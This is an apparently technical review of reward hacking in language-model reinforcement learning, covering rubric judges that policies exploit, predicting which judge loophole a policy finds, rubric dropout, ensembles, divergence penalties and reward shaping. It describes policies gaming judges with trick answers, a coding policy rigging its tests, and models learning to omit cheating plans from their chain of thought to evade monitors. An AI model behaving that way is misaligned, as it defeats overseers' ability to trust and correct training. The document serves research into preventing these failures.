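Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI studied the faults that judges already have. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive model. Three frontier models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the same responses against the same rubrics, but their scores were not used in training.

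Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in both subjects. During training, the researchers compared checkpoints 25 steps apart to find criteria that the judge had newly credited, then measured what share of these new credits, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Subject | Judge | Rejected share of new credits |
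|---|---|---|
| Medical | weak | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | weak | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medical | strong | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | strong | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak judge's reward rose sharply in both subjects, while the panel's reward rose much less and then levelled off. In runs with the strong judge, its reward stayed close to the panel's. In medical runs with the weak judge, increasing the policy from 7 billion parameters to 14 or 32 billion made little difference.

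The judge's accuracy before training is a poor guide to these figures. On medical prompts, the weak judge wrongly credited about 10% of all criteria before training. Yet at least 39% of the new credits were wrong, even though a credit now counted as wrong only if the whole panel rejected it.

Part of the rise from 39% to 65% may not be due to exploitation. Once a policy meets most of the criteria it can honestly meet, mistaken credits make up a larger share of new ones even if their number stays the same. But HealthBench scores suggest a real loss. With the weak judge, the medical policy's score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, its score was still rising at the last checkpoint, where it reached 0.316.

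The researchers used GPT-5.4 to describe all 53,447 wrong credits and sorted the descriptions into three groups. In 36% of cases, the response met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35%, the judge credited something that the response implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic, as the lenient judge did with the rice. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

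Running a panel of frontier models throughout training is expensive, so the team also looked for a stopping signal that needs no judge. They showed the policy the rubric, sampled responses, and measured how much less probable those responses were under the policy without the rubric. A small difference means the policy already writes much as it would if shown the rubric. In all four runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, whereas the training judge's score kept rising until about the end. The signal correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 or more, though two curves that rise and level off together will correlate strongly whatever the cause.

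### What the rubric leaves out

Even a judge that applied the rubric perfectly would reproduce the rubric's flaws. To measure the effect of these flaws, the panel compared responses from the trained and starting policies with and without the rubric. For the medical policy trained with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained policy's responses on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting policy's responses on 78.4% when it didn't.

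The panel also rated five qualities from 1 to 7 without the rubric. After training, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, overall quality by 1.02, relevance by 1.10, and conciseness by 2.91. The trained policy wrote much longer responses with more factual claims, including more false ones.

Comparing the two judges gives a rough estimate of how much of the decline in quality is due to the weak judge. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. If the whole difference is due to the judge, the weak judge accounts for about 58% of the decline in medicine and 81% in science, and the rest comes from the rubric and the strong judge's errors. Each configuration was trained only once, so these percentages could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

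The rubrics mostly rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. These presence criteria had 90.2% of the total weight, while criteria that required the judge to check correctness or the absence of something had 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. A rubric can list the facts an answer should contain, but not all the ways it might mislead or ramble. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics were less lopsided, with 76.1% of the weight on presence criteria and 22.5% on correctness and absence criteria.

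Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational. They did not retrain with more weight on correctness, which would be the direct test. The judgment that quality fell also comes from a panel of language models. The panel's marks on single criteria matched those of medical and science experts about as well as experts match one another, but that doesn't validate its preferences between whole responses.

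### Predicting which fault a policy will find

Some faults are much cruder. *One token to fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that many judges accept a punctuation mark, or an opening phrase with no reasoning after it, as a correct answer. A developer who finds several such faults needs to know which one the policy will learn to exploit during training.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose that it will be the pattern with the greatest exposure, defined as

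exposure = responses per training step × the policy's rate of producing the pattern × the judge's rate of accepting it.

Suppose each training step has 256 responses. A pattern that appears in 4% of them and fools the judge 20% of the time has an exposure of 2.05, or about two undeserved rewards per step. A pattern that appears in 0.3% of responses and fools the judge 90% of the time has an exposure of 0.69. By this account, training should reinforce the first pattern sooner, although a test of the judge alone would rank the second as more dangerous.

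In the experiments, judges compared a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's answers to mathematics problems with reference answers. The policy almost never produced any of the 14 patterns on its own (19 times in 174,760 responses), so the researchers planted each one in its fine-tuning data at a rate of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4%. They then measured how often the policy produced each pattern and how often each judge accepted it, recorded their predictions, and trained the policy for 300 steps.

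Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have predicted the correct pattern in six runs, and the policy's production rate alone in two. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold. In six further runs, the researchers planted only two patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of the simpler predictors gave different predictions. The prediction based on exposure was correct in all six.

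A judge's ordinary accuracy did not reliably predict whether the policy would exploit it. One judge was 97.9% accurate on the policy's answers, but the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The judge it was fine-tuned from was 93.3% accurate, but the policy exploited that one in only one of three runs because it accepted the empty patterns less often.

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, and GRPO's arithmetic suggests why. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight responses in a group, each accepted response has an advantage of

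√(7(1 − q) / (8q)),

where the 7/8 comes from using the sample standard deviation. The judges that proved vulnerable accepted about 20% of responses to hard problems, which gives an advantage of 1.9, and about 64% on easy ones, which gives 0.7. A trick therefore earns much more when honest attempts usually fail.

Exposure predicts which pattern takes hold first, but that pattern may not last. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the other pattern had replaced it by the end. Once nearly every response in a group uses the same pattern, a different one spreads only if the judge accepts it more often than the current one. In four runs, the researchers made the judge reject a known pattern by rule. Another pattern took hold each time, and exposure predicted which one in three of the four runs.

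The prediction covers only patterns that someone has thought to test. The 14 patterns were also blatant and, unless planted, extremely rare. The partial answers that Mahmoud's team found are common in ordinary writing, so their exposure is probably high from the first step.

### Rubric Dropout

A fixed rubric rewards the same features at every training step, so a shortcut that meets one criterion is rewarded every time. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step and computes the reward from the rest. It scores all responses to a prompt in that step on the same remaining criteria, because GRPO compares their rewards with each other. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

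The average effect of dropping criteria is only to shrink every response's lead over its group, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation largely undoes that. What changes is the noise. For a dropout fraction f, the variance of a response's lead is

f(1 − f) × the sum of (weight × lead on that criterion)² over all criteria.

Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of weight 1. One response leads its group by 1 point on a single criterion, and another leads by 0.1 on each of the ten. If each criterion is dropped independently with probability 0.5, both leads average 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first response and 0.16 for the second. Training therefore pushes less consistently towards the response that depends on one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. A shortcut that is rewarded half the time still raises the average reward,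 so it isn't obvious that noise should stop a policy from learning it.

They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, provided the gold score by grading responses on two benchmarks outside the training data. Without dropout, the largest medical policy's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score on the same responses rose to 72%. The table gives averages over steps 400 to 600, in percent. The in-domain columns show the training judge's full-rubric reward on training prompts.

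| Model | Criteria dropped | Gold, medical benchmark | Gold, science benchmark | In-domain, medical | In-domain, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | none | 28.2 | 50.4 | 98.0 | 94.8 |
| 8B | 30% | 29.2 | 56.8 | 97.8 | 96.3 |
| 8B | 50% | 30.1 | 57.4 | 97.6 | 95.7 |
| 4B | none | 23.2 | 41.6 | 96.9 | 96.2 |
| 4B | 30% | 23.9 | 47.0 | 97.1 | 96.7 |
| 4B | 50% | 26.2 | 43.7 | 96.8 | 96.8 |
| 1.7B | none | 16.3 | 34.4 | 97.2 | 92.7 |
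| 1.7B | 30% | 18.0 | 36.8 | 97.0 | 92.5 |
| 1.7B | 50% | 16.3 | 37.8 | 96.6 | 92.2 |

Dropout raised the gold score or left it unchanged in every case, and the in-domain reward barely changed. However, that reward is weak evidence that dropout does no harm, because it is already close to 100% and comes from the judge that the policy has learned to exploit. The paper also gives no gold score for the training subjects.

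Every row in the table is a single run except the 4B medical model with 50% dropout, which the researchers trained twice. The second run scored 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout, so it did not reproduce the 3-point gain in the table. All the medical gains are that size or smaller and could be due to chance. The 8B model's science gains of 6 to 7 points are harder to attribute to chance, although nobody has repeated those runs.

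Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. The 8B science policy lost 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout, compared with 21.5 without it. The policy trained on the full rubric peaked at 67.5%, and stopping training there would have helped far more than dropout did, though finding that peak requires scores from the gold judge.

Rubrics often state one requirement several times, which makes randomly dropping criteria less effective. If two duplicate criteria each have a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a whole. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six comparisons. But the largest gain came from a repeat of the 4B medical experiment, and ordinary dropout had scored 1.1 points higher in the earlier pair of runs.

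Neither version adds a criterion that the rubric's writer forgot. If nothing in the rubric penalizes rambling, no random selection from it will.

### Keeping the chain of thought from graders

A judge could also grade a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its final answer, because a model that is about to cheat sometimes writes down its plan there. But penalizing these plans can teach the model to leave them out and keep cheating. Suppose a coding policy can get a reward of 1 by rigging its tests, and the judge subtracts 1 whenever it finds the plan in the reasoning. Rigging the tests then gets a reward of 0 if the policy writes down its plan and 1 if it doesn't.

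OpenAI's guidelines *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 29 September 2026, recommend that automated graders not see the chain of thought. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, this is meant to keep models from evading monitors that read their reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model that states its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that omits it. The guidelines still call for graders to penalize attempts to exploit the training environment, and they propose live monitoring that can alert a person and pause a run. Such a monitor can read the reasoning without feeding a score back into training.

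A grader that sees only actions and answers will miss any hack that is not visible in them. This restriction may also fail to protect the reasoning completely, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training on the answer can change the reasoning.

Developers can also grade the chain of thought by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's report that this happened in some of the training of its recent models. OpenAI presented evidence that the grading had not made the models harder to monitor, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis.

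## Methods that limit overoptimization

A better judge or a fuller rubric reduces the errors in a reward but never removes them all, so developers also limit how much a policy can gain from the errors that remain. They can keep the policy close to its starting point, discount scores that look unreliable, change the form of the reward, or retrain the reward model as the policy changes.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

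Early stopping can at best recover the highest point of the gold curve, and Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did little more than that. The proxy score also can't be used to choose the stopping point or the penalty coefficient, β. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) needed a β of 0.2 to prevent the gold score from declining when they trained policies on a single reward model with noisy labels, and the policy then gained much less. The right β doesn't carry over between projects, because multiplying all the reward scores by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

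KL also penalizes some extreme changes only slightly, as the heavy-tail example showed. A policy can make a one-in-a-billion response appear 1% of the time with a KL of only 0.15 nats. The chi-squared (χ²) divergence penalizes this change far more. KL is the average of log w over the trained policy's responses, and χ² is the average of w − 1, where w is π(y|x)/π₀(y|x), the factor by which training has multiplied a response's probability. In the example, w is ten million for the rare responses, so χ² is about 100,000.

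*Correlated Proxies*, by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, gives a theoretical reason to prefer χ². Suppose proxy and true reward have a correlation of r, above zero, over the starting policy's behaviour. If we measure each gain in standard deviations of that reward under the starting policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

The proof starts by rescaling both rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 under the starting policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus a remainder e, which has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². The trained policy's average of e equals the starting policy's average of (w − 1) × e. This average is at most √χ² × √(1 − r²) by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The rest of the proxy gain is r times the gain in true reward.

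With r at 0.8 and χ² at 1, for example, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.38. A team could estimate r before training from human ratings of the starting policy's responses. The guarantee disappears quickly as the policy moves away from its starting point. χ² is always at least exp(KL) − 1, so at a KL of 10 nats it is at least 22,000, and the proxy would have to rise by at least 89 standard deviations for the theorem to guarantee any true gain. The theorem therefore supports the choice of penalty but can't guarantee that an ordinary training run improves the true reward.

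*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) makes a similar case for learning from stored comparisons, using a method close to DPO. One of its bounds limits how far the trained policy falls short of any alternative policy. With a well-chosen penalty, the bound's main term grows with the square root of 1 + χ², where χ² is the alternative's divergence from the starting policy. The trained policy can therefore compete with alternatives that the data cover well, but the bound gives no such guarantee for the others. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the paper as mainly theoretical.

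Their experiments varied the type of divergence and whether it compared the policies' actions or their occupancy. A penalty on actions compares the trained and starting policies' choices in each state, while a penalty on occupancy compares how often they reach each state and take each action there. The difference matters when small changes accumulate. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly too little insulin at each step stays close to the starting policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. In a small grid world, a robot is supposed to water tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes look watered.

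The table gives median true reward over five seeds, at the best penalty strength for each method.

| Penalty | Chatbot | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, no training | 16.37 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| None | 9.16 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | 16.81 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| χ² on actions | 16.94 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| KL on state-action occupancy | same as actions | −48.9 | 6.86 |
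| χ² on state-action occupancy | same as actions | −47.6 | 9.17 |

Any penalty is much better than none. For the chatbot, χ² beats KL by 0.13, about half the standard deviation of the KL runs (0.27), so the evidence that χ² gives a better result there is weak. The χ² runs did vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The large improvement in glucose control comes from penalizing occupancy, with either divergence. For a chatbot that writes one response per prompt, penalizing occupancy is identical to penalizing action probabilities, but the two would differ for an agent that takes many steps. Occupancy is also harder to penalize because it has no simple formula, so the method required training a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart.

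The glucose and tomato results use true rewards written into the simulations, while the chatbot result uses a larger reward model as the gold standard. The researchers left out a chatbot trained directly on this larger model because they found that a policy could hack that model too, with enough optimization.

### Combining several reward models

A penalty on movement treats all unfamiliar responses alike, whether or not the reward model scores them correctly. An ensemble, which is a group of reward models that score the same response, gives some indication of which scores to doubt. Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine the scores R₁ to R_k:

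- mean: (R₁ + … + R_k)/k
- minimum: the lowest of the k scores
- variance-penalized: mean − λ × variance of the k scores

Suppose three reward models score two responses, and λ is 0.5.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Variance-penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.00 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Response B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 2.33 | 1.0 | 0.56 |

Model 3 probably overrates B. The mean ranks B first because model 3's error is large enough to outweigh the other two models even after it is divided by three. The minimum and the variance penalty both rank A first. But if models 1 and 2 made the same error and gave B a 5, the variance of B's scores would be zero and all three rules would rank B first.

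The conservative rules would give B a low score even if it really were excellent and only model 3 had scored it correctly. Taking the minimum also requires the models' scores to share a zero point. Otherwise, a model whose scores were all lower than the others' would set every minimum.

Coste's team used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each ensemble had five reward models, mostly of 44 million parameters, trained on the same data with different seeds. The team tested three rules for combining the models' scores: the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, all three reached a final gold score about 30% above that of the average single reward model with clean labels, and about 75% above it when the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels. The gold score did not decline under the minimum or the variance penalty,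 but it did under the mean when labels were noisy.

Under PPO, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty. The penalty's β was 0.01, a twentieth of what a single reward model had needed, and it barely lowered the gold score. This is the paper's best argument for ensembles, because the policy can move further before its score declines. The main PPO comparison used three seeds, and most of the others used one.

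In this experiment, though, the gold model supplied the labels, some of which were flipped at random. Random flips cause somewhat different errors in each reward model, and an ensemble can detect such errors. Human labels also contain consistent preferences, such as a taste for lists, which every member of the ensemble learns. If a shared error has variance s and each member adds an independent error of variance t, the mean of k scores has an error variance of s + t/k. With s and t both at 0.5, going from one model to five lowers the variance from 1.0 to 0.6, but adding more models cannot bring it below 0.5.

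Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that reward models make some errors that differ between models and some that they share. Raising the score from one model didn't reliably raise the score from another trained on the same data, so an ensemble could make use of their differences. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds generalized better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, like those Coste's team had built, and both kinds beat single models. But policies still hacked even the more varied ensembles, because all the members made similar mistakes.

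The two papers are compatible, because disagreement can be useful where it exists even though some faults produce none. Both date from 2023, and later work has mostly tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes a reward model built from merged specialists, reviews several attempts. Some share one network and give each member its own final layer. Others train a small set of added weights for each member, which one comparison found more effective against reward hacking. Still others average the members' weights into a single model. None of these changes helps with mistakes in the labels.

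### Bounding the reward

One can also alter the scores themselves. The simplest change is a bound. For instance, subtract the score of a reference response and apply the logistic function:

bounded reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y) − r(x, reference)))).

The reward is the chance, predicted by the Bradley–Terry formula, that a person prefers the response to the reference response. Raising the response's reward-model score from equal to the reference's to 1 point above it adds 0.23 to the reward, while raising it from 4 points above to 5 adds only 0.011, so training pushes the policy only weakly toward extreme scores.

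Bounding the reward fixes the heavy-tail problem. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy at a KL of K nats can raise the average reward by at most √(K/2), by Pinsker's inequality. In the earlier example, a KL of 0.15 nats raised the average reward by more than 10 points. With the bound, the same KL could raise it by at most 0.27.

Bounding the reward with a logistic function doesn't correct a wrong ranking, because the function preserves the order of the responses to a prompt. Best-of-n therefore picks the same response with or without the bound. GRPO can also undo the bound's compression of large rewards, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If half of a group has a reward gap of 4 and the other half a gap of 5, the advantages are −1 and +1 whether or not the reward is bounded. The rubric rewards in the previous section all lay between 0 and 1, and policies still exploited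 them. A bound is a simple way to limit the effect of enormous errors, but most of the measured faults in reward models are small and consistent.

### Discounting fragile advantages

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) introduces SignCert-PO, a method that estimates how easily a small change in the reward model would reverse the sign of each response's advantage. The sign matters because if a bad response gets a positive advantage, training makes it more likely.

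A reward model's final layer receives a list of numbers h, called features, from the rest of the network and adds them up with weights v, giving a score of v · h plus a constant. For response j in a group, the advantage is therefore A = v · (h_j − h̄), where h̄ is the group's average features. Changing the weights by a vector of length ε changes the advantage by at most ε × ‖h_j − h̄‖. The smallest change that could reverse the sign is

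Δ = |A| / ‖h_j − h̄‖.

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. Suppose two responses have an advantage of 0.5, but the first is at a distance of 1 from the group's average features and the second is at a distance of 10. Dividing the advantage by the distance gives Δ values of 0.5 and 0.05. With ε at 0.1, the multipliers are 0.8 and −1, so training reinforces the first response a little less and makes the second less likely.

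The researchers deliberately choose ε in each batch so that the multiplier is negative for a set share of the responses. A negative multiplier reverses the update, and in their main experiment with a 1-billion-parameter policy, this happened for 40% of responses. Reversing an update is a good deal stronger than "down-weighting", the paper's term for it.

In that experiment, ordinary training drove the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses towards 50%, which is no better than chance. With SignCert-PO, it stayed around 60%. Gold reward in the ordinary run peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 nats and then collapsed. Even stopping at that peak would have given a lower gold reward than SignCert-PO reached. SignCert-PO still needed a large enough KL penalty. When the penalty coefficient β was 0.001, gold reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO.

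The calculation considers changes only to the final layer, though Δ also predicted fairly well which signs would stay the same under random changes to the whole model (a rank correlation of 0.72). A more serious limit is that a robust sign can be wrong. If a reward model scores lists higher so consistently that no small change in its weights would reverse the ranking, SignCert-PO will leave the advantage nearly intact. Ensembles also fail when all their members make the same error.

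### Building a reward from sparse factors

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, try to stop the reward model from learning such preferences in the first place. Their reward is

r(x, y) = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K.

Each θ measures how strongly a response shows some factor, and each Φ is that factor's weight across all responses. None of these numbers can be negative. The model treats them as uncertain, with a prior that favours values near zero. Training maximizes the fit to the comparisons minus a penalty for departing from that prior, so a factor that adds little to the fit should end up with a weight close to zero. The researchers hope that such factors will include length and formatting.

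On a test set in which the worse answers are deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.488 for an ordinary reward model to 0.123. This test measures a known fault directly and needs no gold model. But the prior removes weak factors whether or not they are spurious, so it doesn't remove a bias that predicts human choices well, such as a preference for lists. Correcting a single known bias can also give disappointing results, as it did when Rafailov and colleagues corrected DPO for length.

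The evidence from trained policies is weak. The paper reports average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points over two starting models on eight benchmarks, but the benchmark scores it lists average to gains of 7.5 and 0.2. Two of the eight benchmarks account for nearly all of the 7.5-point gain. For the second model, four of the five competing reward models did better on average.

The researchers also asked two experts to compare 50 pairs of answers from the trained policy and its starting model. The experts preferred the trained policy in 51% of their judgments and the starting model in 31%. One expert favored the trained policy by a much smaller margin than the other, 26 pairs to 21. Human judgment is rare in this literature and welcome. Because the comparison was with the starting model, it shows that training helped, but not whether training with an ordinary reward model would have helped as much.

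### Retraining the reward model

All of these methods keep the reward model fixed while the policy moves away from the responses it learned from. The alternative is to collect new comparisons on the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model, and continue. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to predict the benefit. With d as the square root of the KL, one round gives a gold score of

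R(d) = d × (α − β × log d),

where β is again a fitted coefficient and not the price of KL. Now divide the same distance into k rounds of length d/k, with a fresh reward model for each. Each round contributes (d/k) × (α − β × log(d/k)). Since log(d/k) = log d − log k, the k rounds add up to

d × (α − β × log d) + β × d × log k.

The predicted gain from retraining is therefore β × d × log k. With the invented coefficients used earlier (α = 0.6, β = 0.2), a single round peaks at d = 7.4 with a gold score of 1.48. Covering the same distance in four rounds adds 0.2 × 7.4 × log 4, or 2.05, for a total of 3.53. With k rounds, the peak is also k times as far out and k times as high, so four rounds could reach a gold score of 5.9 at four times the distance.

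The formula would give an unlimited score for an unlimited number of rounds, so Gao and colleagues say that it must break down below some minimum distance per round. They also assume that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up from one round to the next. Retraining doesn't change the α term, so it doesn't remove the loss that they attribute to noise in the proxy.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, by Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi, comes closest to a test. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the gold model had 7 billion. In each of four rounds, the gold model labelled responses to 1,000 instructions, and PPO then ran for 6,000 steps with a very small KL penalty. Nearly all configurations used eight seeds.

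Retraining helped. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL distance exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive at that distance with every method of combining the comparisons, provided each round restarted from the original policy. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Using only the latest 1,000, or a sample of 1,000 from all rounds, worked less well but still did better than the first round, so fresh comparisons help even when the total number used stays the same.

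The improvements shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. If α and β had stayed constant, every round would have been equally valuable. The pattern may be partly due to the amount of data. If gains grow with √(log M), the form that fitted best in several settings of *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, then going from 1,000 to 2,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by 0.13, the next 1,000 by 0.07, and the next by 0.05. Separating the effect of more data from the effect of fresh data would require a single round with 4,000 comparisons of the original policy's responses.

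The policy each round started from mattered even more. Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable option. When each round continued from the previous round's final policy, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, because the policy's outputs had become too uniform for further training to fix. Starting each round from weights partway between the previous round's initial and final weights produced steady improvement but didn't fix the worst runs.

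The experiment supports retraining in general and suggests that the coefficients change between rounds, but it doesn't test the prediction of β × d × log k from Gao's formula. That prediction is for a fixed distance divided into shorter rounds, while Wolf and colleagues ran every round at full length. Continuing from the last policy, which lets distances add up, didn't work, but the formula itself predicts a loss in every round if each round goes past the point where its gain is used up. Restarting, which worked, doesn't accumulate distance. Wolf and colleagues also didn't fit the formula to their curves. A direct test would cover one fixed distance in one, two and four rounds.

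The same study also tested whether combining old and new reward models could replace pooling the data from each round. With the smaller reward models, neither averaging the scores nor averaging the weights did much better than using the latest model alone. With the larger ones, averaging the scores did almost as well as pooling the data by the fourth round. The rounds are not guaranteed to converge on a stable reward model, because a small change in the reward can produce a large change in the policy, and so in the next set of comparisons.

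### Methods tested under the same conditions

Most of these papers compare a new method with ordinary training and one or two other methods. Each paper uses its own models and data, so their percentages can't be ranked against each other. Ono and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing five methods on the same tasks with the same starting policies and gold models. The table shows the percentage of the policy's responses that the gold model preferred to a human-written reference. P stands for Pythia and Q for Qwen2.5, and the number after each letter is the parameter count in billions.

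| Method | Reddit, P 1 | Reddit, Q 1.5 | Reddit, P 2.8 | Reddit, Q 3 | AlpacaFarm, Q 1.5 | AlpacaFarm, Q 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Ordinary training | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble, variance-penalized | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
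| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

Ordinary training here is GRPO without division by the standard deviation. BSPO changes reward model training to make the model more robust on unfamiliar responses. AdvPO estimates the reward model's uncertainty from its features and training data, then optimizes a pessimistic version of the reward.

SignCert-PO has the highest figure in five of the six columns, but only two of those leads are clear. With the 3-billion-parameter policies, its lead over AdvPO is about two points or less, which is within the variation between seeds. On the Reddit task with the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, SignCert-PO does no better than ordinary training and scores 12 points below BSPO. It adds negligible computation, whereas AdvPO took around 50% longer per step.

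Surprisingly, the ensemble did worse than ordinary training in all four Reddit columns but better in both AlpacaFarm columns. Ono's team used three smaller reward models to keep the total size equal, while Coste's team had compared five models with one model of the same size as each member. Some of the advantage Coste's team found may therefore have come from the extra computation. That can't be the whole explanation, because using larger members didn't solve the problem in the ensemble's worst case, where it scored 6.1%.

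The comparison leaves out χ² penalties, the sparse-factor reward model and retraining, and several entries for the ensemble, BSPO and AdvPO come from a single seed. Like the results of Coste's and Wolf's teams, all the figures depend on a gold model, here either an 8-billion-parameter reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano. The researchers used the gold win rate to choose each method's settings. This is fair between the methods but makes all of them look better, because a team without a gold reward would have to choose the penalty strength or the share of reversed updates some other way.

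## Sparse environment rewards and shaping rewards written by language models

If the environment can detect success, a developer can avoid many of the errors of a learned reward model by rewarding only success. An agent that receives 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise can't increase its reward through length, flattery or formatting. But the policy learns nothing until an attempt succeeds, and early in training almost none do.

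### How little a rare success teaches

If a policy solves a problem 1% of the time and GRPO samples 16 attempts, the chance that all 16 fail is 0.99¹⁶, or 85%. When they all fail, every advantage is zero and the group gives no gradient. If exactly one attempt succeeds, its advantage is 3.9 and each failure gets −0.26, so the update strongly reinforces the success. At a success rate of 0.1%, 98% of groups contain no success. Sampling 256 attempts at the 1% rate lowers the share of groups without a success to 8%, but takes 16 times as much computation.

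PPO's value function doesn't solve the problem. If the agent has never reached the goal, the value function correctly predicts zero reward everywhere, so the advantages are again zero.

Sparse rewards are harder to learn from when a task has several stages, because the probabilities of completing each stage multiply. In DoorKey, a task from the MiniGrid collection of small grid worlds, an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. If an untrained agent had a 10% chance of completing each stage, it would on average reach the goal once in 1,000 attempts but pick up the key once in ten. A bonus for picking up the key would therefore let it start learning much sooner. Adding such intermediate rewards is called reward shaping.

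### Collecting a bonus in a loop

The university lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives an example of shaping that goes wrong. A bicycle moves along a row of positions towards a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it rolls forward and back. Without discounting or a time limit, it can collect more reward by doing this forever than by reaching the goal.

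Klassen also cites a real case from 1998. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for moving towards its goal but did not penalize it for moving away, so it learned to circle its starting point.

In Klassen's example, the remedy is to charge 3 for each step back. Rolling forward and back then costs 2, exactly as it did before the designer added any bonus. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a general rule. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add to the reward for moving from s to s′

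F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, by which a reward loses value for each step of delay. Over an episode that visits s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever route the agent took. Every policy's expected return from a given start changes by the same amount, so the best policy and the order of the others stay the same. The shaped reward is therefore unhackable by the strict definition of Skalse and colleagues.

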